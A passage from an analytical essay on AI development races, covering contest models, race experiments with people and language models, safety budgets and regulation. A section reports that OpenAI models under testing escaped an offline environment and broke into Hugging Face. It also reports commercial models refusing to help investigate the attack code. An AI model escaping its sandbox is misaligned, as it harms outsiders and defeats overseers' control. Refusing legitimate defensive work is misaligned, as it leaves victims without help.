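Whether rivals cut their effort or gamble without cutting it matters for safety, because only a cut in effort might slow the frontier. The models' predictions differ on this, mostly because the models include different kinds of gambles.

Contestants may also accept gambles that lose money on average. In *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013), each contestant privately watches a quantity that moves at random and decides when to stop. The contestant who stops at the highest value wins the whole prize, and anyone whose quantity falls to zero is bankrupt and must stop.

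Suppose two firms each start with a value of 50, which neither rises nor falls on average. If one firm kept its 50, the other could continue until it had either 51 or nothing, and would win 98 percent of the time. Neither firm can therefore rely on keeping its 50. In the equilibrium Feng and Hobson describe, each firm's final value is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its starting value.

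Seel and Strack find that contestants' average losses are largest when the quantity tends to fall at an intermediate rate. If it has no tendency to fall, they lose nothing on average by gambling, and if it tends to fall steeply, they stop early. In between, they gamble long enough to lose a lot. A developer choosing among expensive long shots might likewise waste the most on those that look only somewhat unfavourable.

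### When a gamble on capability is also dangerous

A gamble on capability need not raise accident risk. The company can test the result before release, and if the gamble succeeds, the model may be no more dangerous than one a rival already sells.

A gamble can raise accident risk when danger doesn't rise in proportion to capability. If it did, a gamble with the same average score as the safe option wouldn't change the average risk. But suppose models that score below 60 are harmless and those that score 60 or more have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. A certain score of 50 carries no risk, while an even chance of 35 or 65 carries a 5 percent risk. For a developer already at 65, an even chance of 50 or 80 would halve the risk. So variance is most worrying when developers are just short of a dangerous threshold.

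When the danger depends on the most advanced model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, that model tends to be more capable if several developers gamble. Suppose three developers, each with a score of 50, take independent gambles with even odds of ending at 40 or 60. At least one of them reaches 60 seven times out of eight, so the best score averages 57.5, although each developer's own average is still 50.

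A gamble can also be dangerous because the method is unfamiliar. A new way of training may give a model behaviour that existing tests were not designed to detect, even if its capability is ordinary. The same unfamiliarity creates the uncertainty that attracts a laggard to the method.

Developers would accept some of this danger. Suppose each gamble by the three evenly matched rivals carries an independent 8 percent chance of an accident that destroys all three companies' revenue. Each rival still does better by gambling, whatever the others do. If all three gamble, there is a 22 percent chance of at least one accident, and each developer's expected revenue falls from 33.3 to 26.0 percent of the market's value.

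Skipping a test to release a model sooner makes the developer faster for certain and adds accident risk, whereas a gamble with the same average only widens the range of possible outcomes. A leader who would refuse a gamble on capability might still skip the test, because speed is valuable at any position on the curve. Evidence from AI race experiments that people cut corners is therefore not necessarily evidence that they seek variance.

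### An AI race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had 340 people complete an online race in pairs, with each person acting as a company developing a technology. The basic results depend heavily on the game's payoffs.

In each round both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Safe player got 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

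Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. A setback took away all the player's earnings from the race, but only players who won or tied could have one.

The payoff calculations of Fernández Domingos and Han give the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

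| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, playing Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the opponent, and both do much better if both play Safe. But players can also change their choices during the race, and one Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that round raises the prize from 50 to 100 and carries a setback risk of only 6.7 percent.

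Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent treatment and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent treatment. In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, a significant difference.

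The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In a regression that treated each influence separately, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe. This fits the payoff table, where a player does better by choosing Unsafe if the opponent does.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title implies. People who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. But in the regressions, being ahead was associated with significantly fewer Unsafe choices only after both players had chosen Safe, and only when the researchers controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without that control). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. These analyses were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading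 them as causal, because a player's position results from earlier choices.

The experiment also does not cleanly test variance-seeking. Unsafe development gives a certain gain in speed, so a laggard can use it to catch up without gambling on capability. The chance of a setback makes earnings more variable, but only for players who reach first place.

### The same race played by language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors, so it isn't an independent replication. Two copies of a model played against each other, and the researchers compared their first five rounds with those of the human players.

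GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17 percent of rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano in 54 percent, close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models chose it in 73 to 83 percent of rounds. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices changed much less with the risk.

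The theory behind the game also implies a sharp change in behaviour between levels of risk. Pham and colleagues calculate that in the theory's main version, where strategies that earn more spread through a population, players would choose Unsafe 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of the time at the three levels. People behaved very differently, and Fernández Domingos and Han obtained a better fit by assuming that people's choices contain a lot of noise.

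The most relevant results on position come from races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 19.7 percent of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33.1 percent when it was last, which resembles the human pattern. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the order reversed, with rates of 63.2 percent for leaders and 50.2 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues think the reversal may arise because Unsafe choices move a player into the lead. The same problem affects the human data, where it would hide part of any tendency for players who are behind to take risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in 83 to 87 percent of decisions regardless of its position.

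The models also may not have understood the race. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. Relabelling the two actions with neutral letters changed some of its choices, although the game was the same. These results don't show that the seven other models were equally confused, but they are a reason not to treat those models' choices as considered strategies or as predictions of what AI companies would do.

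### Replacing the leader's prize with shares

In both experiments, the leader at the end won a prize of 100, so they are closer to a winner-take-all race than to a contest for market share. The income in each round does work like a share contest, because the players divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player pays 1 for its precautions. But spread over nine rounds, the prize is worth about 11 units a round, nearly three times the amount the players share.

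The underlying model comes from earlier work on AI races. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, distinguish a short race, where the final prize outweighs the income along the way, from a long one, where the income matters more. In the short race, unsafe development spreads at some levels of risk even though everyone would be better off with safe development. In the long race, developers can be too cautious when the risk is low. The experiments have tested only something like the short race.

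Suppose the players instead divided the 100 in proportion to their steps. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would get 60 rather than all 100. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, that player would expect to earn 32.6 in total, compared with 59 from playing Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player would expect 27.2 from playing Unsafe and 45.4 from playing Safe. Safe would then be the better choice against either opponent, whereas with the leader's prize it is better only against a Safe one.

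The single Unsafe round would also no longer be worthwhile. It would raise the player's share of the 100 from 50 to 51.4, but the 6.7 percent risk of a setback would outweigh that gain and the extra income. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe development would still be worthwhile under either rule, because the private risk would be too small to offset even a modest gain. Neither experiment tested these predictions, since the leader's prize was the same in every treatment.

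## Safety that customers notice and safety that only slows development

In both race experiments, playing Safe made a company slower and earned it nothing extra from customers. But many real precautions win customers. If a developer stops its model from making up legal citations or leaking clients' files, the product is both safer and easier to sell. The third premise of the case for market share, that developers take more precautions than they would in a winner-take-all race, therefore needs to be tested separately for visible and hidden safety. Visible safety is the kind customers can perceive and will pay for. Hidden safety, such as protection against rare catastrophes, is the kind they can't perceive or don't value.

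### One budget with three uses

Let each developer divide a fixed budget into a fraction c for capability, v for visible safety and h for hidden safety. Customers respond to capability and visible safety, with weights a and b, so developer i's market share is

$$s_i = \frac{(c_i^{\,a} v_i^{\,b})^r}{(c_1^{\,a} v_1^{\,b})^r + \dots + (c_n^{\,a} v_n^{\,b})^r}$$

Hidden safety doesn't affect the developer's market share. It only lowers P, the chance of an accident that destroys the developer's revenue. As in the earlier three-developer example, P is 30 percent with no hidden safety, and each percent of the budget spent on it removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. This gives $P = 0.3e^{-kh}$, where h is the fraction of the budget spent on hidden safety and $k = 10$.

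A developer has divided its budget well when one more dollar would add the same expected revenue in each use:

$$\frac{r\,a(1-s)}{c} = \frac{r\,b(1-s)}{v} = \frac{kP}{1-P}$$

The first equation simplifies to c/v = a/b. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, the developer spends four dollars on capability for every dollar on visible safety, whatever its market share and however decisive the contest. Decisiveness r appears in the terms for capability and visible safety but not in the term for hidden safety. A higher r therefore makes both of the things customers notice more profitable and leaves the return on hidden safety where it was. For three equal developers, the budgets are:

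| Decisiveness r | Capability | Visible safety | Hidden safety | Chance of an accident at each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 18.9% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Premise 3 holds for hidden safety if r is low. When r is 10, the contest is practically winner-take-all, and three evenly matched rivals spend nothing on hidden safety. In a gentler share contest, they spend 14.3 percent of their budgets on it. For visible safety the premise is backwards, because developers spend more on it as the contest becomes more decisive. Anyone who judged the industry by its visible safety work would think that fiercer competition was helping, even as the chance of an accident quadrupled.

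As before, developers take no hidden precautions if an accident would harm only outsiders. In that case, they split the budget 80 to 20 for any value of r.

When customers care more about safety but no less about capability, firms shift their budgets toward the safety customers can see and away from the safety they can't. If b rises to 0.5, with a still at 0.8 and r at 1, visible safety's share of the budget rises from 17.1 to 33.8 percent. Most of the increase comes from capability, which falls to 54.1 percent, but hidden safety also falls, from 14.3 to 12.1 percent. Hidden safety becomes a worse investment because customers now respond more to what they can see. It would keep its share only if customers cared correspondingly less about capability.

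### Companies that build on another company's model

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website usually rents the underlying model, but the agency takes the blame if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this arrangement with one model provider and several downstream firms that build products on its model. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before choosing how much to produce, as in Cournot competition. Accidents raise a firm's costs, and more training data makes them rarer.

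Tsoy finds that downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry. If five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and each doubling of safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm collects about 53 percent more data than would maximize industry profit. Developers overspend on visible safety in the three-use budget for the same reason, since a customer who moves from one developer to another adds nothing to the total.

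Adding competitors doesn't make each firm more careful. At the same level of product substitutability, each of ten firms would collect a third less data than each of two, because it would sell less and so save less by preventing accidents.

The provider may underinvest in safety. In Tsoy's main model, it isn't liable for accidents and gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Bargaining leaves part of that gain with the firms. If the provider gets half of it through a subscription fee, and 100 of its examples are only as useful as 10 of a firm's own because they are less relevant to the firm's business, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximize joint profit, as long as the firms are also training. The firms make up the shortfall, so the product is no less safe, but every firm pays for work the provider could have done once for all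 of them.

Competition can therefore produce a good deal of safety against ordinary errors. Tsoy's model covers only these errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This limit matters because a travel agency can correct what its chatbot says about cancellations, but it can't make up for a provider that protects its model poorly from theft or tests it in an insecure environment.

Liability has a modest role in this market. If a regulator shifts part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability raises investment if more training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it may lower investment by making the business less profitable.

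### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule can also change how much safety work one company leaves to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a generalist that builds a model to some level of safety and a specialist that adapts it for one use and can raise that level. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 in the paper's simplest example, for a final level of 0.5.

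If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop investing. The specialist must then reach 0.49 alone, and can still make a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost zero.

A lower floor reduces safety more. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.38 reduces it from 0.5 to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak floor on specialists that backfires, provided both sides get part of the revenue.

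Minimum safety levels for both companies can raise safety and payoffs together. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final safety level doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not get this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist would break its promise once the generalist had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

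Weak rules can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's quadratic costs and lack of downstream competition. The models differ most clearly in what a downstream firm does when its supplier does less. Tsoy's firms top up the safety training to the level that suits them, with or without a rule, so a weak floor gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so a generalist that cuts back loses revenue unless a rule forces the specialist to fill the gap.

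Real firms probably do some of both. They can filter a chatbot's answers or train it further on their own documents, but many lack the staff to notice if the underlying AI model becomes less safe. In both theoretical models, customers or firms gain from the extra safety, so the results apply to visible safety. A minimum standard for hidden safety that constrained every frontier developer equally would work differently, because they would all lose capability together and their market shares would not change.

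### Stricter demands on the largest company

Companies often face unequal safety demands. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that an established company faces more public scrutiny than a newcomer, and that laws often single out models trained with the most resources. In their model, both companies train on data that they can label for performance or for safety. Labelling more of it for safety makes the product perform worse. Each company chooses the mix that gives the best performance while keeping unsafe behaviour below the level that would damage its reputation, and this limit is stricter for the established company.

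The newcomer can then match the established company's performance with much less data. If its safety limit is even slightly looser, it needs only a finite amount of data to match an established company with unlimited data. In an example with settings chosen to resemble language models, the newcomer at first needs as much additional data as the established company gets. Once the established company's dataset passes a certain size, increasing it 16-fold raises the newcomer's requirement only eightfold, and eventually the requirement stops rising.

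Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as good for competition, since it lowers the barrier to entry. It is less good for safety, because customers drawn by better performance move to the company with the looser limit. In the three-use budget with r at 3, for example, if public pressure makes one of the three developers spend 15 percent of its budget on hidden safety while the others stay at 5.4 percent, its market share falls from 33.3 to 26.6 percent.

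The effect shrinks when safety and performance align more closely. As the safe answer gets closer to the useful one, the established company gives up less performance for safety, and a newcomer needs more data to catch up.

### Where actual precautions fall

AI companies' precautions include red-teaming (attacking their own models to find faults), alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and refusals (responses in which a model declines a request).

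| Precaution | What customers notice | Likely effect on market share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failed tasks and outages | Raises it |
| Data security | Leaks, and the results of security audits | Raises it, mainly among business customers |
| Refusals | Each request that the model declines | Lowers it among the customers refused |
| Red-teaming | Fewer bad answers, but not tests for help with weapons | Raises it a little or not at all |
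| Delayed release | The wait for a better model | Lowers it |
| Alignment research | A model that follows instructions better, but not work on the risks of future systems | Depends on the project |

Customers can notice a precaution without wanting it. A refusal to explain how to make a toxin protects strangers, but the customer who asked would have preferred an answer. By the definition used here, the refusal is hidden safety even though the customer sees it, because the customer won't pay for it. Refusals are also more expensive for a developer than other hidden safety, such as secret tests, because they can directly drive customers away.

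In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Each person rated several answers to the same prompt. After adjusting for which model wrote the answer, a one standard deviation increase in refusals and phrases disclaiming the model's abilities as an AI lowered the rating by 2.14 points. Caution phrases and caveats made almost no difference (0.05 points), while a one standard deviation increase in length raised the rating by 5.56 points.

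The penalty is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt. It was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have expected some reticence. The raters were paid participants trying out chatbots, and their scores don't show whether a company would cancel a contract over refusals.

Alignment research often improves both visible and hidden safety. For example, training a model on human ratings can teach it both to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. If a quarter of every dollar spent on visible safety also counts as hidden safety, the chance of an accident with r at 10 falls from 30 to 17.6 percent, although developers still spend nothing on hidden safety itself. With r at 1, the chance stays at 7.2 percent because each developer cuts its separate spending on hidden safety from 14.3 to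 8.5 percent of the budget and moves the money to visible safety. The overlap reduces accident risk most in the fierce contests where developers would otherwise neglect hidden safety.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a safety measure that AI customers don't normally see failed conspicuously. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

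Spending data show little sign that customers punished OpenAI. The best-known figures come from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses, mostly in the United States. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (The Decoder) reported that in April 2026, before the attack, 34.4 percent of the companies on Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. The November update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), found that businesses' AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October to a new peak. Spending on tokens rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic.

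Other figures also show the market growing. *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the top 1 percent of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July. Kharazian's figure for October is $10,200, 38 percent higher if both use the same measure. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September and that the proportion had risen steadily.

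These numbers rule out a collapse in demand but not a modest loss of customers. A company that left OpenAI in August would already be missing from September's total, so its departure wouldn't affect October's growth. Total spending can also rise while customers move between developers, or because each customer uses more tokens. A better test would follow the same companies from June to September and compare their spending on OpenAI with their spending on its rivals.

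Even a clean result would show little about how customers react to danger in general, because the attack didn't hurt OpenAI's paying customers. The Finnish technology site ETN reported in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the attackers stole no critical information. A leak of customers' own documents would probably have caused a stronger reaction.

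The attack did lead Hugging Face to change tools, but because commercial models were too cautious to help it investigate. They refused to process the attack code because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Jacobs reports that GLM 5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and helped to contain the breach. According to ETN, Wolf said at Slush, a start-up event in Helsinki, that the company had tried several models first.

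Wolf also pointed out that the features that make open models useful to defenders can help attackers. Refusals that stop criminals can also block their victims, so a developer that could distinguish between the two would lose fewer customers and keep the protection.

Part of the industry's response was safety work that helps sell products. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence, Perrigo reports, and many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what its models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for security research, instead of suing. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. If it never does, it will have paid its victim little for the attack, much as in the earlier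 case where an accident harms only outsiders.

### Whether customers can judge safety

In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency but ahead of creativity. When they judged actual answers, they did not rate those with more caution phrases as safer (the standardized association was −0.01). They may be right, since a caveat may not make an answer safer.

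In the same study, participants who gave an attribute high priority tended to prefer models that other participants had rated highly on it, which is better news for developers with a good reputation. But that result is an average over seven attributes, and participants judged safety from a single answer, which reveals nothing about a company's security or its plans for more dangerous systems.

Customers learn quickly about failures that happen often. If one model fails at 2 percent of tasks and another at 4 percent, a company that gives each of them 1,000 tasks will see about 20 failures from one and 40 from the other. Customers can't compare developers this way on rare accidents. If one developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance, the first has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and the second has about a 99 percent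 chance. Customers would learn little about which developer is safer from ten years without a catastrophe, and no AI company has sold the same kind of model for that long.

Better information wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a company choosing a supplier bears only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its own purchase hardly changes the risk. Business customers often ask software suppliers for security audits because a leak would expose their own data. They could also ask for evidence about catastrophic risk, but each would be limiting its choice of models mostly for other people's benefit. A government that buys AI has a stronger reason to ask, since it is responsible for the public.

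Even a weak preference for hidden safety could matter if customers had reliable information about it. Suppose an independent auditor publishes each developer's level of hidden safety, and customers give it a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for visible safety. With r at 10, each developer spends 6.4 percent of its budget on hidden safety instead of nothing, and its chance of an accident falls from 30 to 15.9 percent. If accidents harm only outsiders, it still spends 4.8 percent. The benefit depends on the auditor measuring the right thing, because developers will spend the money on whatever raises the published score.

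Developers could also share safety research, since they give up little by sharing work that doesn't attract customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists practices that laboratories could adopt together, including joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power and agreed pauses. Most of these are safety measures that customers don't see. Felstead thinks there may be some profit motive for safe AI if the market or fear of regulation demands it, but that competition can distort this motive and worries about antitrust law may discourage cooperation.

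An agreement to share results may not reduce accidents much unless developers also agree to keep up their spending. If the three developers with r at 3 each benefit fully from one another's hidden-safety research, each has less reason to fund its own and cuts its spending from 5.4 to 1.9 percent of its budget. The savings go into capability and visible safety, and the chance of an accident at each developer falls only from 17.5 to 16.9 percent. If they also agreed to keep spending 5.4 percent each, that chance would fall to 5.9 percent.

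## Market share combined with a decisive prize

The fourth premise of the case for market share is that no decisive prize is large enough to override the incentive to be careful. A developer can sell to today's customers while trying to become the first to automate AI research, and it uses the same chips and staff for both. To see how the two rewards combine, let M be the value of the market and D the value of the decisive prize. (In the discussion of Polborn's model, D stood for a fixed loss from catastrophe.) Developer i's payoff is

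$$M s_i + D p_i - x_i$$

where $s_i$ is its market share and $p_i$ its chance of winning the prize. Both follow the ratio formula, but the market has decisiveness $r_M$ and the prize has decisiveness $r_D$. The wish to win, which the contest experiments revealed, enters in the same way as a prize that pays no money.

### Effort with two rewards

Each reward gives its own return on effort, and a developer stops when the two returns together equal the cost:

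$$x_i = r_M M s_i(1-s_i) + r_D D p_i(1-p_i)$$

With n equal developers, $s_i$ and $p_i$ are both 1/n, so

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,(r_M M + r_D D)$$

Suppose three developers compete for a market of 100 with $r_M$ at 0.5 and a prize of 25 with $r_D$ at 2. The market alone would draw 11.1 of effort from each developer, and the prize draws another 11.1. The prize is a fifth of the total value but accounts for half the effort. Premise 4 therefore requires the prize to be small even after it is multiplied by its decisiveness, $r_D$.

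The prize also lowers each developer's profit from 22.2 to 19.4, because together the three spend an extra 33.3 to compete for a prize of 25. They all stay in the contest because they also earn market revenue. If the prize were the only reward, they would not all compete for it with fixed efforts, because each would lose 2.8.

Precautions depend on the average decisiveness of the two rewards, weighted by their value, which here is (50 + 50)/125, or 0.8. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each percent of capability a developer gives up removes about a tenth of its remaining accident risk, and that an accident destroys everything the developer would have earned. The chance of an accident at each developer is then 3.2 percent with the market alone, 5.1 percent with both rewards, and 11.8 percent with the prize alone. Market revenue gives developers something to lose, so they are more careful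 than they would be with the prize alone, even though the revenue adds to their total effort.

The effort formula fails when the prize is too decisive. With D at 5 and $r_D$ at 10, it again gives 22.2 for each developer. But if two developers spent that much, the third would do better to spend about 9, give up on the prize and rely on its market share. That would leave it with 15.1 instead of 12.8. In such an industry, some companies might race for the prize while others just sold their products.

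### A prize that depends on arrival dates

Gan gives the most detailed account of an AI race for a prize of this kind. In his model, laboratory n's payoff is

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

H is the industry's cumulative hazard, so the first factor is the chance that no catastrophe wipes out every laboratory's stake. $T_n$ is the date when the laboratory reaches AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Here r is the monthly discount rate, not decisiveness. B is a fixed stake that each laboratory keeps no matter which one leads, and Π is the prize for commercial leadership. The logit formula allots the prize by arrival date, with sensitivity κ per month.

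Because B doesn't depend on who leads, it acts like a market with zero decisiveness. All the competitive pressure comes from the prize, and none comes from customer revenue along the way. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's total value (π = 1/2).

A laboratory deciding whether to take another month compares what the month costs it with the hazard the month removes. With three equal laboratories, discounting makes a month's delay cost 0.25 percent of the payoff, and the worse odds of winning the prize cost another 2.5 percent. That makes 2.75 percent. But one laboratory's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It will therefore accept the month only if an industry-wide delay would cut the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. For N laboratories, the hurdle is

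$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The 8.3 percent hurdle consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 because each laboratory counts only part of the hazard, and 7.5 for the contest. If a rule set the same research share for every laboratory, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because a delay by all of them would leave each one's chance of the prize unchanged.

Under Gan's assumptions, the difference in outcomes is enormous.

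| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Laboratories that spend so little on research still finish, because their compute doubles every six months. The delay is valuable because safety research continues meanwhile, and its findings lower the danger at every later level of capability. If safety research produced no lasting findings, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. The common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, but it ignores what customers lose by waiting and what outsiders lose in a catastrophe.

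### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan compares two explanations for the gap between 75 and 6 percent, the contest for the prize and the diluted incentive to avoid hazard. If he first makes the prize independent of speed, the risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each laboratory count all the hazard that its own research adds, the hurdle falls to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

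The order of the calculation matters because the two forces multiply each other. Dilution raises the prize's 2.5 percent to 7.5 percent, so removing either force removes most of the hurdle. The prize's share comes out at 91 percent in one order and 39 percent in the other, so the first figure does not mean that the prize causes 91 percent of the danger.

Adding laboratories raises the hurdle, and with it the speed of the race.

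| Laboratories | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |

This is the opposite of Polborn's finding that two rivals are the most dangerous number. The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead has its own fixed hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle peaks at three laboratories, although total risk still rises.

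### What the calibration assumes

Gan fits κ to an assumed racing speed instead of measuring it, so the model cannot be evidence that laboratories race this fast. The outcome is also sensitive to κ. If κ is halved, research takes 8 percent of compute and the risk is 49 percent. If κ is doubled, laboratories race at the maximum and the risk is 81 percent.

The assumed speed determines only the product κπ, so a large prize that depends weakly on arriving first would fit as well as a small prize that depends strongly on arriving first.

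Safety effort is also fixed, at 5 percent of compute. A laboratory free to choose would move customers' compute into safety, because that compute adds nothing to its payoff in this model. The only precaution a laboratory can take is therefore to go slower, and the model cannot show whether competitors cut corners on testing or security.

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 percent instead, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second. The average is 44 percent, so the diluted incentive explains more of the gap than the prize does. Below about 12 percent, this account of the race fails, because another month is worth so little that discounting and dilution would push laboratories past the assumed speed even without a prize.

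That last case is plausible, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. He replies that the probability should be higher for a full-speed race, because the survey estimates also allow for slower ones. If the risk is low even at full speed, impatience and shared danger could explain the race without a decisive prize.

The model leaves out customer revenue, and this omission may matter as much. Serving customers and doing research use the same chips, so a laboratory that cared about current sales would have a reason to move some compute out of research. But better AI systems also attract customers, which is a reason to keep compute in research, and the model can't show which effect is larger.

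### Open publication and restraint by one laboratory

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Gan shows that this would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule. The prize would still exist, but speed would not help any laboratory win it. Each laboratory's research would also add in full to the shared hazard, so each would take into account all of the hazard it added.

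The result holds only if laboratories publish all their research immediately. A laboratory that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept some research private would regain a reason to hurry. The model also does not account for foreign rivals reading the published findings.

Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the rule's 0.06 percent research share, the other two slow from 50 percent to 35. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. Whether rivals slow in response to a small restraint depends on the prize. When one laboratory drops back, the others are more likely to win, so they gain more from extra speed but also have a larger expected payoff at risk. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three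 times each laboratory's fixed stake, which is exactly the baseline ratio, and speed up if it is less.

### The White House Accord

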